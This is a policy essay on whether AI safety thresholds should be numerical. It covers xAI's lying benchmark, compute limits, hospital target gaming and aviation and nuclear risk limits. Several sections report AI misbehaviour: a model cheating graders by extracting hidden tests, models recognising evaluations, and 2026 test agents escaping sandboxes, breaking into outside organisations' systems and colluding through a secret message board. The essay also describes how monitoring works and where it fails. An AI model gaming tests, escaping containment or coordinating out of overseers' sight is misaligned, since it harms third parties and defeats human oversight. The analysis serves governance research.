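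The causal effect occurs when someone acts on the proxy, or on something that affects it, in a way that breaks its link with the goal. For example, a teacher can raise pupils' grades by changing them, without teaching anyone anything. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes what may be a milder case. xAI tests its models on MASK, which compares a model's answer under pressure to lie with what it separately says it believes, and counts a lie when the two conflict. Grok 4.20 lied on 27% of the questions, down from 43% for Grok 4, "possibly due to improved instruction-following". But xAI also says that better obedience to system prompts, the standing instructions set by whoever deploys the model, made Grok 4.20 more likely to go along with prompts that encouraged misuse. It did so in 32% of xAI's test scenarios, twice the rate for Grok 4. If xAI is right about both causes, related changes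 made the model look safer on a measure that has a limit and less safe on one that has none.

The adversarial effect requires another party that has its own aims and knows which measure the regulator will use. Manheim and Garrabrant recount the story, perhaps untrue, that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A developer could stop training just short of a compute threshold, much as some firms stay just below a legal size limit. The AI model can also be the other party, since models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently during it.

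### xAI's limit on lying

xAI's record shows what happened to a benchmark score that was supposed to decide releases. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on 20 August 2025, promised "quantitative thresholds", among them the 50% limit on MASK. The scores below come from xAI's own model cards. Sycophancy here is how often a model gives up its answer when the user suggests a wrong one, and it had no limit.

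| Model | Date of model card | Lies on MASK (limit: under 50%) | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 43% | 7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Late August 2025 | 71.9% | Not compared here |
| Grok 4.1, reasoning before it answers | November 2025 | 49% | 19% |
| Grok 4.1, answering directly | November 2025 | 46% | 23% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version of MASK | 4% |

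Within about a week, xAI broke the limit by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied far more often than the limit allowed. The company argued that the model had weaker dangerous abilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant, so the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns". The argument has some merit, but the framework's limit had no exception for coding models. If a company can add exceptions after seeing a score, an exact threshold constrains it no more than a vague one.

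Grok 4.1 then passed by one point. MASK has 1,000 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and a result of 49% can't be distinguished from one at the limit. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that honesty training had reduced the model's lying, yet both versions lied more often than Grok 4, and sycophancy roughly tripled. Outsiders could not have noticed if xAI had picked a favourable set-up, though none of this is evidence that it did.

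xAI's other limit, of 1 answer in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, shows how much a set-up can matter. The filter on Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions when users asked them plainly and 20% when they added text designed to trick the system. The model might still have refused some of the questions that got through. Even so, the system could be well inside the limit or far outside it depending on whether the test included tricks, and xAI's wording didn't specify that.

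Critics objected from the start to the limit on lying. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a 2025 blog post, argues that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment", the danger that an AI system will pursue goals of its own with disastrous results. It also calls a 50% threshold "comically bad", and a coda questions why coding should count as harmless when the worry is loss of control. The objection about MASK's relevance is the more serious one, because xAI could have lowered the limit to 5% without showing that a model below it was any less likely to escape its developers' control.

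xAI has since dropped the limit. Its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), from the end of December, kept both numbers and promised more. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect since 30 June, contains no benchmark or figure. It commits the company to accept a model only if its risks are acceptable, with a safety margin, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI no longer publishes a score that a model must meet before release, but it still runs a version of the test, since SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card*, issued under the developer's newer name, has a section on "MASK-Rectified".

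xAI chose the old limit badly and did not enforce it, but an outsider could still see from the model card that 71.9 was above the limit of 50 and say so publicly within days. Nobody could identify a breach in the same way under the new wording.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026 METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different estimates. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

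METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures and gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most, so the interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

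There is a case for each way of counting cheating. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, so treating cheating as failure makes sense when measuring ordinary programming skill. But the model might have been able to do some of those tasks honestly, and dropping them avoids penalising it for its choice of method. If the worry is a model that breaks into other people's systems, skill at exploiting flaws is part of the danger, so a regulator might reasonably count the exploits as successes. If a law required extra safeguards at a time horizon of 50 hours, the model would be under the threshold by METR's standard method and over it by the other two.

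METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead used other test results, supplied by OpenAI, and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI research. METR published this under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the post, though METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. So METR settled the matter by judgement after the measurement had failed. Anyone writing a rule based on the number alone would have had to foresee a model that cheated this much and specify in advance how to treat cheating.

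### Training compute: the longest record

Training compute should be harder to game than a test score because it costs a great deal of money and leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity bills. The American government started using it as a threshold in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 uses the same figure to define a "frontier model". The EU settled on a threshold of 10²⁵ in December 2023.

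Both figures were meant to pick out the largest models of the time or the next ones. The European Commission explained that 10²⁵ would capture OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google DeepMind's Gemini. The American figure was higher than the training compute of any model then known, so the duties would begin with a later generation. Nobody had calculated that models become dangerous at either figure. Training compute was still a decent guide to capability in 2023. OpenAI had increased it about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, and each had been much more capable than the last.

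That pattern broke with GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Developers first pre-train a model to predict enormous amounts of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and solve problems. Until recently they typically used 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use post-training to teach models to reason step by step, and Epoch estimates that these techniques let a developer cut pre-training roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch's illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match its old performance with $20 million and $2 million, which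 cuts the total cost by about nine-tenths.

GPT-5 wasn't an isolated case. Epoch notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. The compute used for the very largest models grew fivefold a year, or about 56-fold over that period, and some of those models were no better than the smaller ones. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch analyst who believes that OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If they are right, leading models that used up to three times that amount would be over the European threshold but under the Californian one.

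According to Epoch, OpenAI chose a smaller model because post-training gave better returns and competition was pushing it to release something. Epoch does not suggest that any law influenced the decision, so Goodhart's law does not quite apply. Compute became a less reliable proxy for capability without anyone trying to game it. Still, a developer that wants to stay under a compute threshold could use the same approach without giving up much performance. The change may be temporary, since Epoch expected OpenAI's next flagship to need more compute than GPT-4.5, once the company had learned to use post-training on a larger scale.

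The definition of training compute leaves more room for deliberate avoidance, because a threshold such as the EU's 10²⁵ operations is exact only once it is settled which computations count. Epoch counts only the final training run, and points out that a large model can generate training data for a small one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, uses another 4 × 10²⁴ to generate practice problems with it, and trains a small model on them with 8 × 10²⁴. If only the final run counts, the small model is below the EU's threshold. The preamble to the AI Act also counts the generation of synthetic data, which brings the total to 1.2 × 10²⁵ and puts the model over. If the large model's own training counted too, the small model would also be over California's threshold.

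The EU also allows exceptions to its threshold. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but its developer can try to rebut this by showing that the model lacks the capabilities the law is concerned with. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. These exceptions protect against a misleading number but make the outcome less predictable, since a developer at 9 × 10²⁴ operations can't be certain of escaping the heavier duties. California's definition has no such exceptions, although a state agency must recommend updates to it every year from 2027. A developer can therefore calculate whether its model meets California's definition, but a highly capable model trained with less compute than the threshold would escape the law.

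### Hospital waiting times in England

Public services have a longer history with exact targets than AI companies do. In 2001 the British government began publishing star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services in England. Managers could lose their jobs over a poor rating. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compares the results with the evidence of manipulation.

Reported performance improved greatly under England's star ratings. In 2002, 23% of emergency department patients spent more than four hours there, and by the second quarter of 2004 only 5.3% did. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Before the ratings some managed only 40%, but by the end of 2002–03 even the worst reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for a planned hospital admission. The shares were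 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, none of which had star ratings.

Much of the data came from the organisations being assessed, and Bevan and Hood found no systematic audit of it. About a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. One such service's recorded times spike at eight minutes, where the number of calls should decline smoothly. Services also classified calls differently, and the share they counted as life-threatening ranged from under 10% to over 50%. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a limit on waiting for a bed by moving trolleys into hallways and calling them beds.

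The worst harm occurred in care that no target covered. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards it, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result.

Bevan and Hood do not know how much of the improvement was real. Official figures for 2004–05 showed that 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 77% of surveyed patients reported this, up from 69% two years earlier. LSE, the London university where Bevan worked, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who has "no doubt" that the targets worked and says waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". The targets seem to have brought both real improvement and a good deal of cheating. The studies Bevan and Hood cite found gaming in between 7% and 33% of organisations. A government that had abandoned the targets because of this gaming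 would probably have lost some of the real improvement too.

AI thresholds can be manipulated in the same ways, since developers run most of their own tests, define the categories and report the results. The manipulation would also be harder for outsiders to detect. Journalists could ask patients how long they had waited, but nobody outside a company has first-hand experience of how dangerous an unreleased model is.

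### What the remedies cost

Keeping the test secret is the obvious way to stop developers from training on it. Bevan and Hood propose something similar for public services, where the procedure is public but some details stay uncertain until afterwards. They compare it to speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on or what speed sets them off. An AI safety institute could likewise publish a threshold and the kind of questions it asks, but not the questions themselves. But a developer might then spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training before learning which side of the threshold its model is on. Outsiders also can't judge whether a secret test is any good. And GPT-5.6 Sol searched for hidden tests, so the examiner has to keep them from the model as well as from the company.

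Using several measures makes it harder to benefit from one lucky result. In the earlier example, the model that lies 52% of the time had a 31% chance of passing the 50% limit with one set-up. If it had to pass three independent tests with the same margins, its chance would fall to about 3%. But a model with a true rate of 48%, which ought to pass, would fail at least one of the three about two-thirds of the time. A developer that reported the lowest of five results on each test would still get the worse model through about 60% of the time. Extra measures also don't cover everything that matters. Bevan and Hood cite the economists Holmström and Milgrom, whose economic model implies that neither a few good measures nor many poor ones will prevent serious distortion when important parts of the job go unmeasured.

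Regulators can also change the test often to give developers less time to adapt to it, but they then lose the comparison over time that makes numbers useful. xAI has used MASK, a modified MASK and a "rectified" MASK in under a year, and a reader cannot tell how much of the fall from 43% to 27% came from the model rather than the new version of the test. Frequent changes to the threshold itself are harder on developers, who plan large models a year or more ahead. A company that starts training under one exact threshold and finishes under another has no more certainty than if the rule had been vague.

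Among the ways to limit gaming, auditing reduces predictability the least. Bevan and Hood recommend independent data checks and random visits. For AI, this would mean that developers record a test's set-up with an outside body before running it and log every run. They would still know the test and the threshold in advance, and would lose only the ability to choose which result to report. The outside body would need access to unreleased models and confidential methods, which companies have so far granted sparingly. Auditing the tests also can't reveal a danger for which no test exists.

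## Which hazards do measured thresholds miss?

A measured threshold covers only the dangers that someone has written a test for. It can miss a hazard because nobody listed it, or because the test for a listed hazard does not detect it. A threshold that applies to a single model can also miss dangers that come from many systems together or from the way a company uses the model. All three kinds of miss occurred in 2026, when AI agents broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking skill.

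### Hazards left off the list

Anthropic says its policy is an attempt to address risks "not present at the time the policy is written". In October 2024 it stopped using tests fixed in advance, partly because they "may miss emerging risks". But flexible testing helps only with the hazards a company has decided to test for, and Anthropic has changed its list of those hazards several times.

In the same October revision, Anthropic demoted its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. The threshold became a "checkpoint" that prompts more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Anthropic explained that the abilities it had first chosen did not justify stronger safeguards by themselves. A forum post, *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, pointed out that the policy had also narrowed from "containment",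 which in principle includes stopping a model from escaping, to security against theft alone.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, released in February 2026, removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risks, along with all references to cyber operations. Cyber operations had been a capability under "active assessment", not a formal category. According to GovAI, the new policy does not explain the removals, but Anthropic may have concluded that these risks are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The same version added a threshold for sabotage by misaligned AI.

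In its risk report that month, Anthropic said it focuses on threats that are likely to cause great damage and in which AI would play a clear role. It gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless it has specific reasons to expect AI to change the pattern. It argues that studying a few threats closely produces better safeguards than studying many in less depth. This is sensible for a company with limited staff, but past attacks are a poor guide to the risk that AI will make rare attacks easier. Amazon's trial found material uplift only for radiological weapons, and a company without a radiological threshold might never have run that trial.

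Anthropic seems to regard hacking as a serious risk in other contexts. A proposed regulatory framework on its website lists offensive cyber operations among the four kinds of catastrophic risk that the law should prioritise. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls it "odd, even now" that the company's August 2026 report leaves cyber risks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that hacking alone is not catastrophic enough, but thinks a company has to deal with it in practice.

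### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their sealed environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had entered the systems of three organisations during similar tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

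| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's three incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for hacking ability at the time | "High" and "Critical" levels for cybersecurity | None |
| What set off the response | A security alert on 19 July about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July |
| First steps | Stopped the test runs, then paused its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet | Reviewed 141,006 test runs and stopped all cyber evaluations |

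OpenAI's thresholds covered the ability involved, but it is unclear which level the models had reached. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High. A model is Critical if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-defended systems, or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

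Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI and Tyler Johnson of the watchdog Midas Project thought the models appeared to meet the definition. Johnson also thought this could be disputed, because the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in July may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

The threshold did affect a different model, Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company monitored Astra whenever it used tools because of the 7 August finding that the model might be Critical. The first restrictions in July had followed directly from the break-in.

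Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents reaching the internet and leaving each other messages without permission in late May, more than seven weeks before the alert. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant what the team had seen was, and they let the hacking tests resume after some repairs. A rule that any unauthorised internet access stops the tests would have applied in May, although it does not measure how capable the model is.

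Anthropic had no cyber threshold. The nearest of its four thresholds, on misaligned AI, applies only to systems that a company relies on heavily and gives extensive access to sensitive assets. The incidents took place on machines with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and the company attributed them mainly to operational failure. A defender of the policy could say that it concerns catastrophes, whereas the worst of these incidents exposed several hundred rows of one organisation's data. But the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so a more harmful attack might also have gone unnoticed.

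### Why the test scores gave no warning

OpenAI's agents carried out a break-in while taking a test with 898 tasks, and a threshold based on their score could not have detected it. The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, which made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Most of the agents had already cheated to find the answer that the grader required, but they carried on because they wrongly inferred that the grader also checked their method. OpenAI concludes that they did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

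Anthropic's models used basic techniques, so their attacks would not have been good evidence that they had crossed a threshold for advanced hacking ability. The models differed in how they behaved once there were signs that a target was real. The older Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the target was real in all four of its runs, but this did not make it stop, while the newest model stopped without prompting. A test of skill would probably still rank the newest model as more dangerous.

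Such behaviour can also be too rare for ordinary testing to find. Six of the 141,006 runs involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. If Anthropic had read 1,000 runs chosen at random, it would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

Tests also stop being useful when models' capabilities exceed what they can measure, as had already happened with Anthropic's biology tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the August risk report, in which Anthropic says it is less confident about an unreleased model because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

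Developers may also test only the part of a hazard that is easy to measure. Anthropic's automated research threshold covers energy, robotics and weapons development as well as AI. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research, partly because it is "more tractable to assess" than the other fields. The company also thinks current models are best suited to AI research, and that AI research could lead to the other dangers. But a model that greatly sped up weapons development without speeding up AI research could meet the threshold as written without triggering any of its tests.

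### Many agents and many companies

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an independent analysis by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research focused on how OpenAI's agents collaborated through a secret message board. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work separately. By pooling their discoveries and computing power, they achieved far more than OpenAI thinks any of them might have alone.

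An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a break-in takes three steps and an agent has a 1-in-200 chance of working out each one. Its chance of working out all three is one in eight million, which a tester would reasonably treat as zero. Now suppose that 500 agents each try every step once and share what they find. The group has about a 92% chance of working out any given step, and about a 77% chance of working out all three. Because the model is the same, both cases would fall on the same side of a threshold based on one agent's success rate.

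The danger also depends on where a company runs a model and with which safeguards. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for its hacking tests to measure what the models could do, and had not applied its monitoring to every run with tools. A company has to test a model to learn which side of a capability threshold it is on, so the most dangerous use of a new model may come before the company knows the result. OpenAI now plans to change its framework to reflect "the environments in which they operate". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023, and that OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the breach.

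Once other businesses build products on a model, its developer has less control over these conditions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) finds that developers' frameworks generally assess capabilities, but that risk management at this later stage is "relatively less mature".

Risk can also add up across companies. If ten developers each accept a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing a disaster, and the risks are independent, the public faces a yearly chance of about one in a hundred. Anthropic based its 2026 rewrite on the related point that overall risk depends on several developers. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the danger from competitors' models. That tells the public about the total risk, but no company's threshold limits that total.

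### Would a list in words have done better?

Every threshold that might have applied to the break-ins was qualitative. Anthropic's list omitted hacking, and OpenAI's cybersecurity levels are descriptions without figures. The incidents are therefore not evidence that quantitative thresholds miss more hazards than qualitative ones. If nobody thinks of a danger, or a company decides to drop it, there will be no threshold of either kind for it. Either kind can also fail to cover a group of agents if it was written for a single model.

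Qualitative definitions do have an advantage when the hazard is on the list but the test misses it. Calvin and Johnson could compare the events of July with the definition of Critical because it describes what a model can do without specifying how that must be shown. If OpenAI had instead defined Critical as solving 80% of the tasks on a particular test, the break-in would not have counted as evidence. But even with the qualitative definition, outsiders could only argue that the model had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI could decline to answer.

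A company can keep this advantage and still use numbers if it treats a high score as sufficient but not necessary to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold. A low score would then not rule out a crossing when other evidence suggested danger. The company would lose some certainty, since it could no longer rely on a low score to know that a model is under the threshold.

### Clauses that leave the list open

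The EU's Code of Practice names four risks that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also requires them to look for other systemic risks. A company that took this requirement seriously might have added cooperation between supposedly separate agents in the spring of 2026, particularly after its own staff had seen it. The requirement can therefore cover hazards that its drafters never considered. But companies do the search themselves, and to prove a breach, a regulator would have to show that the company should have found the hazard at the time. The requirement also includes no numerical threshold or description of a capability that would signal when to act.

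Legal definitions based on outcomes, such as California's, can cover methods of attack that nobody foresaw. California's law applies only to harm from a few kinds of conduct, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The break-ins involved conduct of this kind, but neither company reported harm anywhere near the law's minimum of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

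The Californian definition concerns foreseeable risks, so a developer is supposed to consider a harm before it happens. But it doesn't tell the developer which abilities to watch for, and a harm becomes easy to identify only once it has occurred. The regulatory proposal on Anthropic's website has a similar weakness, since its definitions of an incident include harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and loss of control that causes death or injury. Another of its definitions could give earlier warning, because it covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

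Companies can also act when no clause requires it. Anthropic stopped its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious runs, though it had no cyber threshold. In its policy, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that its commitments don't cover, but nobody could have held it to that if it had continued.

OpenAI's new monitoring checks what models do as they work, so it does not require anyone to have measured an ability first. Automated systems search the most capable models' actions and reasoning for signs such as unauthorised access or data theft. If they flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI alerts its staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. Monitoring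 could catch a hazard that has no capability threshold, but only after a model has begun to act, and only if the monitors can recognise the hazard. For its investigation, OpenAI improved the monitors with hindsight to detect the kinds of behaviour seen in July, so their performance in that investigation is little guide to how well they would detect something new.

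## Can AI risk be given a numerical limit, as in aviation and nuclear power?

A limit on the probability of harm would also cover hazards that nobody has written a test for, because it applies to the harm however a model causes it. Aviation and nuclear regulators have used such limits for decades, and people who want AI companies to say how much risk they accept often cite these limits. In both industries the main requirement is written in words, and the number helps engineers and regulators decide whether a design meets it.

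### One in a billion per flight hour

American rules for large aircraft require that any system failure that would cause a catastrophe be "extremely improbable". *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, defines this as a failure that nobody expects to happen during the total operational life of all aircraft of a given type. For manufacturers who calculate probabilities, the phrase means an average probability of about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per hour of flight.

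The FAA pairs words with numbers in the same way for less severe failures. The last column of the table assumes a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours.

| Effect of the failure | Highest likelihood allowed, in words | Highest probability per flight hour | Occurrences in the invented fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor: a little more work for the crew, some discomfort | "Probable": at least once in the life of each aircraft | About 10⁻³ | 60,000 |
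| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | "Remote": not in every aircraft's life, but several times across a number of aircraft | About 10⁻⁵ | 600 |
| Hazardous: a crew that can't be relied on, or a few deaths | "Extremely remote": a few times in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁷ | 6 |
| Catastrophic: multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | "Extremely improbable": never expected in the life of all aircraft of the type | About 10⁻⁹ | 0.06 |

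A given catastrophic failure at the numerical limit would have about a 6% chance of happening at some point in the fleet's life, which fits the verbal definition "never expected" fairly well.

The figure of one in a billion comes from British work on Concorde, the supersonic airliner, in the 1960s. The regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems. Accidents of that sort should therefore happen less than once in 10 million hours. It was impractical to check that all possible failures together stayed below this rate, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 kinds of catastrophic failure and gave each an equal share:

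10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹

All three inputs to the derivation are round numbers, and the figure of 100 kinds of catastrophic failure per aircraft was assumed for convenience. An aircraft with 300 kinds, each exactly at the limit, would have three times the total risk regulators intended. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the values, but it now justifies them by experience in service, which it says has shown the resulting level of safety to be acceptable.

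Engineers estimate a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, because flight testing can't confirm a limit as low as one failure in a billion flight hours. To be 95% confident of that rate, a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without the failure, which would take one aircraft about 340,000 years. If a system has two independent channels and each fails about once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. A fleet of 100 aircraft can check the failure rate of one channel in about a year. But multiplying the rates works only if the channels are independent. If one in every thousand failures of the first channel also disables the second, perhaps because the same leak reaches both, the combined rate is one in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for shared causes separately.

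The FAA does not treat the number as decisive. It accepts a calculated value up to about three times the limit, and sometimes higher, as "on the order of" one in a billion. A low calculated value is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable the manufacturer believes it to be. This rule is the strictest part of the standard, and it is qualitative, since an inspector can check it from the design without knowing any probabilities.

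Some causes of accidents fall outside the calculation. The FAA does not consider it feasible to estimate the probability of errors by crews and maintenance staff, and its definition of an external event excludes sabotage. For complex systems that nobody can test exhaustively, it allows manufacturers to rely on "development assurance", a disciplined process for finding and correcting design mistakes. This process becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. A large AI model is much more like these systems than like a hydraulic pump with a known failure rate.

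### A tenth of one percent of existing risks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, adopted its safety goals in 1986 after years of drafts. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in 2025, gives the final text. One goal is that nuclear plants should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". The other is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than the risk from competing ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

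The commission attached two numerical objectives to these goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of dying in all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

At the time, about 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer. The yearly limits are therefore:

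- prompt death: 0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one in two million
- fatal cancer: 0.001 × 2 × 10⁻³ = 2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 500,000

These inputs are far better than those behind the aviation figure because they come from death certificates. The 0.1% is a judgement. The commission argued that at this level people near a plant should have no special concern about it, though many in the industry had thought 1% more appropriate. The commission also said that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. Meeting the numbers is therefore good evidence that a plant meets the goals, but missing them does not prove that it falls short.

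The result also depends on whose risk is counted. For prompt deaths, the commission counted people within a mile of the site, who would be in the most danger. For cancer, the 1983 draft covered everyone within 50 miles. A group of senior NRC staff preferred 10 miles, and the NRC's advisory committee agreed. With a 50-mile radius, a plant could meet the limit by averaging a high risk to its neighbours with a tiny risk to a city 40 miles away.

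The 1983 draft had a third number: a large-scale melting of the reactor core should normally happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. The commission had originally proposed it as a proxy for deaths, which engineers could estimate less reliably because they also depend on such things as the containment building and the evacuation. In its 1986 statement, the commission dropped the figure and promised a programme to give "reasonable assurance" that a severe core accident would not happen at an American plant. Regulators in many countries now rely mainly on a limit like the one the commission dropped.

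The NRC introduced its numerical safety goals cautiously. During a two-year trial, it kept them out of licensing decisions and compared them with decisions it had already made. The two mostly agreed, although this depended on how the staff applied the goals and treated uncertainty. The final statement was not a regulation, according to the NRC, but it influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants need safety improvements. The NRC left sabotage and the theft of nuclear material out of the 1983 draft because it had no basis for measuring those risks.

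### The same calculation for AI

To limit the probability that an AI model contributes to an incident that kills at least 1,000 people, a regulator using the aviation method would need the inputs in the table.

| Input | Aircraft systems | AI models | Data for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of severe accidents | About one per million flight hours | Yearly rate of incidents on this scale in which AI could play a part | Missing: past attacks and outbreaks are too few and too varied to give a rate |
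| Share that the limit covers | 10%, by rough estimate | Share of those incidents that AI would cause or make possible | Missing: no incident on this scale to count |
| Number of ways to fail | 100, by assumption | Number of ways in which a model could contribute | Missing: a general-purpose model has no complete list |
| Unit of exposure | Flight hour | A year of one model, a year of one developer, or one conversation | A choice, which data can't settle |
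| Check on the result | Decades of service | Years of use without a catastrophe | Too short to test a small probability |

A regulator could guess the missing inputs. If incidents on this scale happened once a century, AI were allowed 10% of that rate, and 100 routes led to such an incident, each route would get a limit of one in 100,000 a year. Dividing that among ten developers would give each a limit of one in a million. But each of the first three guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The limit for one route and one developer could then be anywhere from one in a thousand to one in a billion a year.

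The nuclear method avoids the first of these problems because it starts from risks that governments already record. But it limits the risk to each individual, which works for reactors because few people live next to one. A yearly risk of one in two million is tiny for each person within a mile of a reactor. If all AI developers together could impose that risk on eight billion people, the limit would permit 4,000 expected deaths a year, the same as a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills eight million. For a technology that could harm people anywhere, a limit on the total risk would matter much more.

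Regulators in other fields set limits on total risk, but the limits vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and the country. British rules for transporting dangerous substances are the loosest, and Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels are the strictest. An AI regulator copying an existing limit could therefore choose between values that differ by a factor of up to 100,000.

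The limit would also have to be converted into something that a developer can test. Suppose that groups make A serious attempts a year to kill on this scale, that each has a probability p of success without AI, and that a model multiplies this probability by u. The model then adds a yearly risk of

A × p × (u − 1)

If there is one attempt every ten years and one attempt in a thousand would succeed, A × p is one in 10,000. Under a limit of one in a million, the highest permitted u is 1.01, so the model may raise the chance of success by 1%. If only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed, the same limit permits a doubling. The interval for uplift in the large laboratory trial of 2025 ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the trial could not show compliance in either case. The formula also assumes that AI does not change the number of attempts, although a model that made success more likely might well encourage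 more people to try.

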